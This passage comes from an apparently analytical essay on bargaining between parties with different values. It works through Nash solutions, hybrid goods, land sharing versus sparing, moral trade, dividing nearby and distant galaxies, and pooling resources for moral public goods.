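They can still agree to use the hybrid on part of the land. Let z be the share they use for the hybrid, with the rest going to the stronger party's ideal. The stronger party's utility is 1 − 0.2z and the weaker party's is 0.8z. The stronger party gains from the deal only if z is below 0.5, and the weaker party only if z is above 0.125. The product of their gains is

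(0.1 − 0.2z) × (0.8z − 0.1).

This is zero at both limits and largest halfway between them, at z = 0.3125. The Nash solution therefore uses the hybrid on 31.25% of the land and the stronger party's pure optimum on the other 68.75%. The stronger party gets a utility of 0.9375 and the weaker party gets 0.25.

This deal is part blend and part territory. The stronger party keeps a large territory that it runs entirely by its own values. The weaker party gives up its small territory for a partial say over a larger shared area. No hectare is quite as it would wish, but its utility is two and a half times what it was before.

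If the weaker party starts with a share q, the same calculation gives z = q / (2h(1 − h)), capped at 1. The table shows the results for a hybrid worth 0.8 to each party.

| Weaker party's initial share | Land used for the hybrid | Stronger party's utility | Weaker party's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.6% | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 31.25% | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 62.5% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 93.75% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
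| 32% to 50% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Once the weaker party has 32% of the resources, all resources go to the hybrid and both sides do equally well. A better hybrid lowers this threshold. If the beings who combine bliss and wisdom are worth 95% of the ideal to both sides, a party with only 9.5% of the resources can get the whole world devoted to those beings, which raises its utility tenfold. The twofold limit applies only to parties that start with equal shares. In general, a party that starts with a share s can multiply its utility by at most 1/s, so a party that starts with 90% can gain at most 11%.

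These results depend on the weaker party being able to keep its land if the talks fail. If the stronger party could seize the last tenth, the disagreement point would be 1 and 0, and every hectare of hybrid would leave the stronger party worse off, so it would build none.

### How near misses decide the matter

So far h has been a given number. When the possible designs lie on a scale, h depends on how fast a party's satisfaction falls as the design moves away from that party's ideal.

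Suppose the wilderness party and the city party are deciding what fraction of each hectare to build on. The wilderness party's ideal is 0 and the city party's is 1. Both care about every hectare in the region, whoever controls it. People often care about moral questions this way. Janeba (2006) observes in *Moral Federalism* that issues such as abortion and assisted suicide are so contentious because people have preferences about what others do as well as their own choices.

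The parties are considering two deals. Under the first, they build on half of every hectare. Under the second, they leave half the region untouched and build over the other half completely. Each party's loss on a hectare depends on the distance d between its ideal and what is there, and its overall loss is the average over the region. The table gives each party's loss, which is the same for both parties.

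| Loss at distance d | Policy of 0.5 everywhere | Half the region at 0, half at 1 | Better deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| d² | 0.25 | 0.50 | Uniform policy |
| d | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| √d | 0.71 | 0.50 | Division |

The uniform policy puts every hectare at a distance of 0.5 from each party's ideal, while the division puts half the hectares at 0 and half at 1. The average distance is 0.5 under both deals, so each party's preference depends only on the shape of its loss function. By Jensen's inequality, a curve that bends upward, such as d², has a lower value at the average of several points than the average of its values at those points. The reverse holds for a curve that bends downward, such as √d. Under squared loss, each party therefore prefers the uniform policy's many small misses to the division's fewer large ones, and under square-root loss it prefers the division.

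The reasoning also applies to unequal deals. If three quarters of the region is at 0 and a quarter is at 1, the average policy is 0.25. With squared loss, moving every hectare to 0.25 lowers the wilderness party's loss from 0.25 to 0.06 and the city party's from 0.75 to 0.56. With square-root loss, the same move raises the wilderness party's loss from 0.25 to 0.50 and the city party's from 0.75 to 0.87.

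This is the earlier test in another form. If a hectare at a party's ideal is worth 1 and a hectare at the other's ideal is worth 0, a hectare built halfway between them is worth 1 minus the loss. The values of h are therefore 0.75, 0.5 and 0.29, and only the first is above the threshold. In all three rows, a party's utility rises in proportion to the number of hectares, so the curvature comes entirely from how the party values an imperfect hectare.

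Which shape is realistic probably depends on the issue. Political scientists usually assume that voters' utility is concave in distance, as in the first two rows, so each further step away from the ideal hurts at least as much as the last. Kamada and Kojima (2014), in *Voter Preferences, Polarization, and Electoral Policies*, think this is arguably right for economic policy, but that convex utility may suit moral and religious issues better. With convex utility, as in the third row, the first step away from the ideal hurts most. In their model of two candidates and a polarized electorate, the candidates adopt different policies only if voters' utility is convex enough. If an election involves several issues, the candidates converge on the concave ones and diverge on the convex ones. Kamada and Kojima suggest the link between moral issues and convex utility to motivate their model, but they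 don't test it.

Conevska and Mutlu (2025), in *When Do Voters Stop Caring?*, test the shape of voters' utility using anonymized ballots from millions of people in the 2020 US general election. They used votes on state ballot measures in California and Colorado to estimate how far each group of voters was from the two parties, then looked at who skipped which races. California general elections sometimes have two candidates from the same party. The more conservative voters were, the more often they skipped races between two Democrats, and the harder their votes were to predict. The pattern was reversed in races between two Republicans. If utility were concave, conservative voters would instead care a great deal about the difference between two Democrats. Moderate voters facing a Democrat and a Republican cared more as the candidates moved apart, but then less as the candidates became very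 polarized.

Both patterns suggest a reverse S-shaped curve, which is concave near the ideal and convex far from it. A bell curve has this shape. If each party's utility follows a bell curve, the better deal depends on how far apart their ideals are. In the table, one unit of distance is the distance from an ideal to the point where the curve turns from concave to convex.

| Distance between the ideals | Utility of the midpoint everywhere | Utility of an even division |
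|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

Parties do better by meeting at the midpoint when their ideals are up to about 2.2 apart, and by dividing the resources when their ideals are farther apart. Elections are only indirect evidence for this. People may skip a race because they know little about the candidates, and a voter who can't tell two distant politicians apart might still notice a small change in how society uses a galaxy.

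Sometimes the parties can't divide what they're bargaining over, for example if the region has room for only one airport. Echenique and Núñez propose a rule for such choices. For each party, the rule scores an option by the fraction of all options that the party likes no better. It then picks the option for which the lower of the two scores is highest. If the options run from 0 to 1 and the parties' ideals are at the two ends, the rule picks the midpoint. If the ideal at 1 moves to 0.5, the rule picks 1/3, which each party likes at least as much as two thirds of the options.

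The rule uses only the order of each party's preferences, so it picks the midpoint for parties with ideals at 0 and 1 under all three loss curves in the earlier table. But parties with square-root loss would both prefer a coin toss between the two ends, which gives each an expected loss of 0.50, compared with 0.71 at the midpoint. They can use this lottery even when they can't divide the land, unless they have ruled lotteries out.

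### Diminishing returns do not mix the land

Diminishing returns make parties readier to settle for a moderate amount of what they each want, but not for a moderate version of it everywhere. So we can't assume that parties with diminishing returns will blend while parties with linear returns will divide.

Suppose each party's utility is the square root of the fraction of the region that takes its ideal form. If half the region is wilderness, the wilderness party's utility is 0.71 whether the wilderness is a single block in the north or thousands of small squares between city blocks. The city party's utility is also the same in both layouts. As long as utilities depend only on total amounts, an interleaved layout gives each party the same utility as a partitioned one, however quickly returns diminish.

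You also can't tell from the shape of the Pareto frontier whether a deal divides resources or blends outcomes. Two parties with square-root returns who split the region evenly get 0.71 each, and so do two parties with linear returns who share a hybrid worth 0.71 to each of them. The frontier bulges outward in both cases, though the first pair divides the region and the second shares a blend.

Layout matters when the value of a hectare depends on what is next to it. People in the city may enjoy having woods nearby, which favours mixing, but wolves need large connected ranges, which favours separation. Vincent and Binkley (1993), in *Efficient Multiple-Use Forestry May Require Land-Use Specialization*, warn against assuming that mixing is better. They argue that managers who try to get everything society wants from every piece of forest may produce the wrong amounts of both timber and amenities,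 and may also waste effort. Efficient use of the whole landscape may require different areas to specialize.

Conservationists have a similar debate about farming. Under land sharing, farmers make their fields friendlier to wildlife, which is a blend. Under land sparing, they get higher yields from less land and leave the rest to nature, which is a division. *Sustainable high-yield farming is essential for bending the curve of biodiversity loss* explains that most measures that help wildlife on farmland, such as using less pesticide or keeping wild field margins, also lower yields, so the same harvest takes up more land. But raising yields almost always reduces the wildlife on the farmed land.

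If a wildlife-friendly farm produces half the maximum yield and supports 30% as many birds as a forest, its two values add up to 0.8, which is less than 1, so sparing land for forest is better than sharing it. If the farm supports 70% as many birds, the values add up to 1.2, and sharing is better. *Conserving the Birds of Uganda’s Banana-Coffee Arc* compares the two approaches species by species. Among birds that lose from farming, more species would have larger populations under sparing, however much food or income the land had to provide, while among birds that gain from farming, more would do better under sharing. A majority of all species would do better under sparing. This evidence covers only one region's birds, but it shows that a sensible-looking compromise can be worse for both farming and birds than keeping the two uses apart.

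### Which values leave room for a blend

Tomasik's deal between deep ecologists and animal welfarists combines several kinds of compromise. One part is to start by removing the animals that the ecologists would miss least. This relies on the two sides caring about different animals to different degrees, much as parties can gain by trading resources that they value differently, and it requires no hybrid good. Tomasik also sees diminishing returns on both sides because the most important concerns are satisfied first, which fits this part of the deal.

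Other parts of the deal are hybrids. Some ecologists might accept lifelike robot animals whose capacity to suffer switches off at the right moments, such as when a predator eats them. Others might accept virtual ecosystems that leave out the computations that produce suffering. Ecologists who mainly want the spectacle of wildlife could value these nearly as much as real wildlife, and the welfarists would have far less to object to. Tomasik still expects the robots to suffer somewhat, since they would probably need to in order to function. Some people would also consider them a poor substitute. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that he was glad there were real predators in the woods nearby and found "robot beasties" less satisfying. For ecologists who feel this more strongly than Dennett, h could be close to zero.

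Tomasik's rough figure of 60 for each side covers the whole package, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from hybrids. Tomasik also uses a specific frontier, on which the ecologists' utility is 100 minus a hundredth of the square of the welfarists' utility. If the two sides are equally powerful, the Nash solution on that frontier gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. These figures don't isolate the gain from hybrids either, because the same frontier could describe a world of nature reserves or one full of robot animals.

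Forethought calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. This can be true even when each side's favourite use of resources is mostly worthless to the other. For example, a hedonist might see little value in wise but joyless beings, and someone who cares about wisdom might see little in blissful but foolish ones. But a society of beings who are both blissful and wise could come close to both ideals, because wisdom and bliss needn't conflict.

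Views that are more alike can be harder to combine. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think that worship is what matters, but they worship different deities. Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob have the most in common, yet each would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than with each other. A monastery in a protected forest might suit Annie and Claudia very well, while Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both deities at once. Forethought calls this a "narcissism of small differences" effect. Agents who want different things done with the same part of the world compete for it directly, while agents who care about different parts can often both get what they want.

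Similar values favour a blend only if a design somewhere between the two ideals keeps most of its value for both sides. This holds in the bell-curve example, where parties with similar ideals did best to meet in the middle. Likewise, two people who want slightly different tax rates lose little if the rate is halfway between them. Annie and Bob also have similar values, but they have no such halfway point, because to each of them devotion to the wrong deity is no better than none.

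Technology could also make blends less attractive. Today, people who think only pleasure matters and people who think satisfying preferences matters agree on many improvements, such as better health. But Forethought argues that their ideals will diverge as the power to optimize grows. A life designed for maximal pleasure might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any meaningful preferences left to satisfy. Suppose the best life available today scores 10 on each view's own scale and a healthy, ordinary life scores 8 on both, so h is 0.8. If technology raises the best life on each view to 1,000 but the best shared design only to 300, h falls to 0.3. Both sides would be far better off with the shared design than they are today, but with linear returns and equal power they would do even better by dividing the resources.

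## Trading resources that the parties value differently

The land in the earlier examples was uniform, so two parties with linear returns needed a hybrid good to do better than an even split. If the parties are instead dividing different kinds of resources, and value them in different proportions, each can take more of what it values most, and both can do much better than with an even split.

*Stratified Utopia* has a simple model of this. One party holds "mundane" values, such as raising children, and the other holds "exotic" values, such as maximizing total well-being. They divide nearby resources, which are close to Earth in space and time, and distant ones, such as remote galaxies and the far future. The mundane party weights the nearby resources 100 to 1, and the exotic party weights the distant ones 100 to 1. If the exotic party gets a share x of the nearby resources and a share y of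 the distant ones, the utilities are

mundane party: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

exotic party: x + 100y.

If they split both resources equally, each party gets 50.5. If the mundane party takes everything nearby and the exotic party takes everything distant, each gets 100, just short of the 101 it would get from owning everything. This full specialization is the Nash solution when the equal split is the disagreement point. If the exotic party instead took 1% of the nearby resources as well, it would gain only 0.01, while the mundane party would lose 1.

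The gain comes from the difference in weights, not from diminishing returns, since both utilities are linear in each resource. The difference doesn't have to be very large. The table assumes two equally powerful parties that prefer different resources equally strongly.

| Weight on the preferred resource | Utility from an equal division | Utility from specialization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% of the maximum | 50% |
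| 2 to 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 to 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 100 to 1 | 50% | 99% |

As with hybrid goods, two equal parties with linear returns can at most double what they get from an even split.

### Dates, prices and risks

Parties can gain from trade even if neither prefers the resource that the other wants to give up, as long as they would exchange the two at different rates. Suppose two parties share a region for two centuries. The impatient party values land this century ten times as much as land next century, and the patient party values both equally. If each has half the region in both centuries, each gets 50% of its maximum. If they bargain from this split, the Nash solution gives the impatient party 77.5% of the region this century and none of it next century. The impatient party then gets 70% of its maximum, and the patient party gets 61%.

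They could also trade at market prices. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) describes a standard scheme in which each agent starts with an equal share of all goods and trades until the market reaches equilibrium. When utilities are linear in each good and add up across goods, this market maximizes the product of the agents' utilities, according to *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016). That product uses each agent's total utility, whereas a bargain that starts from equal shares counts only gains over those shares.

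This difference matters to the patient party, which is indifferent between the centuries. Its indifference sets the market price at one hectare now for one hectare later. The impatient party trades all its land in the next century for the whole region in this one, which gives it 91% of its maximum. The patient party stays at 50% and gains nothing. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* has a larger example of the same weakness, in which all the agents but one are single-minded. The single-minded agents can get their whole gain by trading with each other, so the last agent does no better than with an equal share. The market never leaves anyone worse off than an equal share would, but a party with flexible tastes may do better to bargain than to accept the market price.

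Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists several differences between groups that could still make trade worthwhile in a technologically advanced society. Some groups might want star systems with habitable rocky planets, while others might want to preserve especially beautiful parts of the cosmos. Some might care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies, or want resources soon to help people who are alive now. Groups might also differ in their attitude to risk, which would still matter because even a very advanced society may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Bets like the one on the region's climate might become rarer, because people with superintelligent advice would disagree less about what will happen.

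Trading on differences in risk attitude may bring only small gains. Suppose two parties each own half of a safe galaxy and half of a distant one, which has a 50% chance of being useless because aliens are there. One party has linear returns and the other has square-root returns. If the linear party takes the whole distant galaxy and 26% of the safe one, leaving the rest to the other party, the linear party's expected utility rises from 0.75 to 0.76 and the other's from 0.854 to 0.860. Each gains about 1%, compared with the near doubling in the model of nearby and distant resources.

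### Finding out that a good has parts

Parties sometimes bargain over a resource as a single thing even though they value its parts differently. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. At first they see only two options, splitting the orange or fighting over it. On reflection, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker mainly wants the rind, for pastries. If the arborist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind, each gets nearly everything they wanted from the orange.

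In the formal version, the parties first bargain over a single share x. After reflection, which London and Mohseni call value refinement, the parties see two dimensions and can set a separate share for each. A party's utility is then w₁v₁ + w₂v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the values of its shares in the two dimensions and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If one party puts all its weight on the seeds and the other on the rind, the Nash solution moves from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 1).

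London and Mohseni prove a more general theorem, which says that refinement raises both parties' expected utility in the Nash solution. It rests on these assumptions:

- The original bargain is symmetrical, with equal disagreement points and mirror-image preferences.
- Both parties have the same value function for each dimension, with strictly diminishing returns, and utilities add up across dimensions.
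- Each party's present valuation of a share equals its expected valuation after reflection, so nobody expects reflection to make the good as a whole look better or worse.
- The parties think it possible that their weights will turn out to differ.

If the weights turn out to be the same, the parties keep the original deal. The expected gain increases as the correlation between the two parties' weights falls, and it is largest when one party cares about the seeds exactly as much as the other cares about the rind. The model assumes that refinement is free, and London and Mohseni acknowledge that their strategic results rely on common knowledge.

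The doubling in the orange example is a limiting case because it requires linear returns, while the theorem assumes diminishing returns. With square-root returns, for example, each party's utility would rise by 41%, from 0.71 to 1.

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that neither party's payoff in the Nash solution can fall when new options appear and the disagreement point stays fixed. Kalai and Smorodinsky noted in 1975 that this is false in general, according to *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*. Suppose the best deal available gives each party 0.75, and then a deal worth 1 to the first party and 0.7 to the second becomes possible. The product of the gains rises from 0.56 to 0.70, so the Nash solution moves to the new deal and the second party's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The theorem could still be true. With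 linear returns and a disagreement point of zero, the Nash solution is the same as the market outcome, which never leaves anyone below an equal share. But with diminishing returns, the proof needs a further argument.

### Moral trade and its conditions

People can trade what they do as well as what they own. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. He calls the trade pure if both parties think the result is morally better, and mixed if, for example, a vegetarian pays someone to stop eating meat. Two charities that swap a car for a website redesign are not engaged in moral trade, even if their moral views differ, because the swap depends only on what each needs.

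In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about the suffering of farm animals, and her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he likes many vegetarian dishes and eats meat mostly for convenience. Victoria cares about poverty, though much less than about animals, and gives about $100 a year. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. For a small sacrifice, Paul directs several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering.

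Both parties must prefer a trade like this to what would happen without it. Sometimes no single option meets this condition. Ord imagines two people who could achieve more by spending a Sunday afternoon on one project together, but each would rather work alone than join the other's project. They could toss a coin to choose the project, or the person whose project they choose could redirect some donations to the other's favourite charity. Redirecting donations usually works better than tossing a coin, because it adds a second resource that they value differently.

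The larger obstacle is trust, which Ord divides into two kinds. Factual trust is the belief that the other party is keeping the deal. Victoria can't watch Paul's meals, but friends can ask each other, and strangers could show receipts or put up money they forfeit if they cheat. Counterfactual trust is the belief that the other party wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat, and even he may not know. Ord thinks contract law can't help with this, and that short deals between people who know each other are the safest. A related problem is that someone who sees nothing wrong with meat might start eating it in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

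Forethought expects superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible and deals much easier to find and negotiate. This would largely solve the problem of factual trust, since contracts could bind people to do what they agreed. It's less clear that it would solve the problem of counterfactual trust, because a contract can't establish what people would have done without the deal. The same problem could arise with galaxies, because a party with no use for distant ones has a reason to claim them anyway, so that others have to buy them.

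Some people also refuse to put a price on what they value. Tomasik points out that offering people money for something they hold sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they are more open to exchanging it for something else sacred. Barter might therefore allow deals that a market with a single currency would not.

Despite these obstacles, some moral trades have happened on a fairly large scale. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched Ralph Nader supporters in swing states with Al Gore supporters in safe states to swap votes. A vote for Gore was worth more in a swing state, while a vote for Nader counted equally anywhere towards the 5% that would qualify his party for federal funding. Ord reports that thousands of people made offers on such sites. A federal appeals court later held that these swaps were legal as long as no money changed hands.

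### Nearby space for some, distant galaxies for others

The largest potential gains come from space. Suppose most people hold common-sense moral views, on which a good future for the Milky Way would achieve most of the possible value, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible. Forethought suggests that the majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while the utilitarians turn all the other accessible galaxies into their own. Both groups would then get almost everything they want, even if the utilitarians were a very small minority.

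In this deal, the parties differ both in where they want resources and in how much they gain from having more. The utilitarians don't care about location, so they give up only one galaxy in about 20 billion. The majority gives up nearly all of space, but it would gain little from more galaxies. The majority would be harder to satisfy if it cared what the utilitarians did in their galaxies.

*Stratified Utopia* proposes a similar arrangement, in which the region around Earth goes to mundane values and the shells beyond it go to increasingly exotic ones. The essay puts the chance of this outcome at roughly 5%, which it gets by multiplying its estimates for four premises.

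| Premise | Estimate | Main ways it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Resources go to whichever values care about them most | 75% | Humanity dies out first, or the outcome is terrible by everyone's values |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence | 50% | One set of values, or a misaligned AI, takes everything |
| They still want different resources when the allocation happens | 45% | Mundane values come to want distant resources too |
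| The allocation lasts | 30% | Nobody can enforce old agreements, or attack is easier than defence |

The case for efficient allocation is that many processes would lead to it. In a market or a negotiation, the parties would trade away what they care about less. An autocrat with both kinds of values would use each resource for the values to which it mattered most. The essay even argues that a war would have the same result, because each side would use its strength to defend what it valued. That seems doubtful. One reader replied that a real war would more likely end with the winner taking everything, and that an exotic party that won would have little reason to spare Earth.

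People with mundane values might also come to want distant resources. They could tell their AIs to make as much money as possible, and the AIs would then pursue distant galaxies that their owners don't care about. People who want to outrank their neighbours might do the same, although the essay argues that scarce land near Earth would probably carry more prestige than cheap galaxies. Conversations with superintelligent AIs might also persuade people that their own place and time are not special. And distant galaxies would not help settle some existing conflicts over nearby resources. For example, some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount, and others would mourn if it replaced the Al-Aqsa Mosque.

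Tomasik is least confident that the allocation would last. He prefers dividing space to dividing time, because if agents with mundane values had everything for the first million years, someone would eventually arrive to convert their descendants into something else. The universe would be easiest to divide before the first self-replicating probes leave. Once the parties have spread out, he estimates that a single round of negotiation across the Virgo Supercluster, our local group of galaxy clusters, would take about 110 million years, and inspectors who travelled that far would have no one to protect them. But an early deal can last only if the parties' successors keep the same goals for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard to ensure.

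Multiplying the four estimates gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier premises hold, and the writer calls the calculation naive. When a reader complained that the essay worked backwards from an appealing future to arguments for it, the writer agreed and put the likelihood at perhaps 5% to 10%. The model of nearby and distant resources is easier to defend than this forecast because it describes only what the parties could gain if their values differed in this way.

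The arrangement would give one side about 99% of the stars, which the essay admits can look like grabbing. But it argues that the number of stars is a poor measure of what each side receives, because each would be about 99% satisfied.

### When the buyers want the same galaxies

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) uses an auction to show how much the outcome depends on who else wants the distant resources. There are three types of bidders, all of whom hold power after AI has rapidly transformed the world. Easygoers have diminishing returns to resources and care mostly about the Milky Way. Bodhisattvas have linear returns and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings, which the model assumes is the correct goal. Rivals also have linear returns, but their goals are incompatible with those of the bodhisattvas, such as keeping space untouched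 or filling it with copies of themselves.

The easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, while distant galaxies stay cheap. The bodhisattvas and rivals then split the distant galaxies. If B is the number of bodhisattvas, R is the number of rivals, and they are equally rich on average, the bodhisattvas get a fraction B/(R + B) of them. Since nearly all galaxies are distant, this is also roughly the fraction of the possible value that the future achieves.

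The table gives the formula's results for 10,000 equally rich powerholders. The pre-trade column shows what the bodhisattvas would control if everyone kept an equal share of every galaxy.

| Easygoers | Bodhisattvas | Rivals | Bodhisattvas' share before trade | Share of distant galaxies after trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,998 | 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 9,989 | 1 | 10 | 0.01% | 9% |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 25% | 50% |
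| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |

All of the bodhisattvas' gain comes from the easygoers. In the top row, trade multiplies a single bodhisattva's holdings by 5,000, because nearly everyone else gives up distant galaxies for a little more of the Milky Way. In the bottom row there are no easygoers, and trade achieves nothing. A bodhisattva and a rival both value the thousandth distant galaxy as much as the first, and neither cares which galaxies it gets. They would exchange galaxies only one for one, which helps neither. Unless they find a hybrid good, they can only split the resources between them.

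They could still gain a little if their tastes differed in some other way. A rival who wanted to preserve beautiful nebulae might take those and leave the bodhisattva more of the ordinary stars.

The result also depends on having enough powerholders. If 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another 1 in 10,000 is a rival, a random group of 1,000 powerholders has about an 18% chance of including either, so the bodhisattvas' expected share is about 9%. The expected share rises to about 43% with 10,000 powerholders and to almost exactly 50% with a million. Adding more makes the actual share more predictable but doesn't raise the expected share.

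These frequencies are guesses. Forethought puts the frequency of bodhisattvas anywhere between 1 in 4 and 1 in a million, and thinks that rivals may be about as common, since both must care about vast and remote resources. The earlier *Convergence and Compromise* makes a rough guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the general population. If 1 person in 10,000 were an altruist, altruists would be about 0.1% of the people with linear preferences, and if all the others were rivals, the bodhisattvas would get at most about 0.1% of the distant galaxies. If reflection or great wealth turned most of the easygoers into rivals, the bodhisattvas would have hardly anyone left to buy from.

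## Pooling resources for goods that everyone values a little

When bodhisattvas and rivals want the same distant galaxies, they gain nothing by swapping them, and a hybrid good can at most double what two equal parties would get by dividing the resources. If a large number of such parties also valued one other good a little, they could gain far more by all giving up their private aims and spending everything on that good.

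Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) gives an example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill their galaxies with simulated copies of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilizations of flourishing people. Each person values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as the same amount of the shared good, and cares almost nothing for copies of anyone else. Value grows in proportion to the number of galaxies. Without a deal, each person gets one galaxy full of their own copies. If everyone switches to the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to them, which is a thousand times better by their own values.

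To find out when such a deal is worthwhile, suppose that N people each have one unit of resources and a utility of

x + m·y,

where x is what the person spends on a private good, y is what everyone together spends on the shared good, and m is a number below 1. Someone who moves a unit to the shared good alone gives up 1 and gains only m, so nobody does it. If all N people move a unit together, each gives up 1 and gains mN. Pooling therefore leaves nobody worse off if mN ≥ 1, or

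N ≥ 1/m.

In the example, m is 1/1,000, so a thousand people would break even and a million would each gain a thousandfold. When mN is above 1, the Nash solution is to spend everything on the shared good, because this maximizes total utility and divides it equally.

The gain from a shared good keeps growing with N because the good stays the same when more people who value it join, whereas a hybrid good has to meet each new party's demands.

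The number of people matters because it determines how small each person's share is. Someone who owns a fraction s of all resources gets s by spending it privately and m if everyone pools. If m is 1/1,000, anyone with more than 0.1% of all resources would refuse to pool on equal terms. Someone with half of all resources would contribute at most about 0.1% of that half, even if everyone else gave all they had.

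### From poor relief to galaxies

The idea comes from economists' writing on poverty. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) pointed out that someone who is distressed by poverty benefits equally from its relief, whoever pays. People might therefore be willing to give "provided everyone else did", but not without that assurance. Public pressure can provide it in a small community, but this is much harder in a large, impersonal one. Friedman was generally wary of government programmes, but he accepted this as a reason for the state to guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living.

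Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, made the argument more formal. Mutt earns $10,000 a year and Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. If Mutt cares enough, a transfer makes both better off, so one can argue for it without weighing Mutt's utility against Jeff's. With only two people, Mutt would probably give Jeff the money himself. In a large group, each rich person may leave the giving to others, and Hochman and Rodgers suggest that this temptation is the reason for having a government. Kuehn (2022) recounts in *The Hardest of All the Problems* that their colleague James Buchanan at first went even further in defending redistribution, but had largely rejected this approach by the mid-1970s.

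The AI researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term in a post called *moral public goods*, with the example of a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about their own welfare as about all the peasants' combined. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so a dollar raises a peasant's welfare 10,000 times as much as a noble's. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so giving away a dollar is worth only one cent to the noble. A tax that takes a dollar from every noble sends $1,000 to the peasants, which is worth $10 to each noble. In the formula above, m is 0.01 and N is 1,000.

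As the tax rises, the peasants need the money less and the nobles miss it more. If the nobles don't care about each other, they all prefer a tax of 45%, which gives the two classes equal total incomes.

One reader of the post asked why countries coordinate on pollution and arms control but apparently not on foreign aid, if people see poverty relief as a public good. The reader later acknowledged overlooking the World Bank and the international aid target of 0.7% of national income. Weak coordination on aid could mean that most people care very little about distant poverty, or only that nobody can make countries pay.

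### One dictator or ten billion owners

Forethought's second model adds ordinary needs. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion, which is $10,000 each if they divide it equally. Each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, y is what they spend on copies of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. Only the basics have diminishing returns. The table shows total spending in three cases.

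| Who owns the resources | Basics | Copies of the owners | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

After a person has spent x dollars on basics, another dollar spent on them adds 1/(2√x) to that person's utility. This falls to 0.025, the amount a dollar of copies adds, when x reaches $400. The dictator and the uncoordinated owners therefore all spend $400 on basics and the rest on copies. If everyone coordinates, each dollar that a person pays brings $10 billion to the shared good, which adds 0.05 to that person's utility. This is twice what a dollar of copies adds, and more than another dollar of basics adds once x is above $100. Everyone therefore spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good.

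Coordination changes the use of nearly all the world's resources, but it raises each person's utility only from 260 to 505. The gain is modest because people value copies 5 billion times as much as the shared good, and the population is only twice the resulting threshold of 5 billion. Even perfect coordination would direct no money to the shared good if there were 4.9 billion people, but it would direct everything except the money for basics there if there were 5.1 billion.

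Nobody knows how large m will be. Forethought finds it quite plausible that people will value their private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be a few billion. In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought is more sceptical of ratios far above a million, partly because a preference that weak may be psychologically no different from having none. Forethought guesses there that m lies between one millionth and 1, with each factor of ten equally likely. If so, a thousand equally powerful people would be enough in half the cases, and a million would be enough in all of them. Forethought takes this as a reason to distribute power widely, as long as people can coordinate.

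### Why people may wait for others to pay

Suppose that all but one of the million galaxy owners have switched to the shared good. The last owner gains 1 by keeping their galaxy for copies and loses only 0.001 from the shared good. Every owner has the same reason to keep their galaxy, but if they all do, each gets 1 instead of 1,000. Providers of some other public goods can charge the people who benefit. Harbours, for example, may once have funded lighthouses from ships' entry fees. But nobody can stop people who haven't contributed to a flourishing civilization from being glad that it exists.

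Governments solve this problem by taxing everyone, including people who place no value on the good. But they might not fund the goods that a minority would like to pool for. Social norms can also get people to contribute, but Forethought doubts that they work well in communities of more than a few thousand people.

Forethought at first hoped that people with superintelligent help could write voluntary contracts instead. In an assurance contract, people pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, nobody can free-ride, but one refusal cancels the deal. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied decisions that need everyone's consent when each person privately knows what the project is worth to them. They proved that under mild conditions, the chance that a group approves a worthwhile project approaches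 zero as the group grows.

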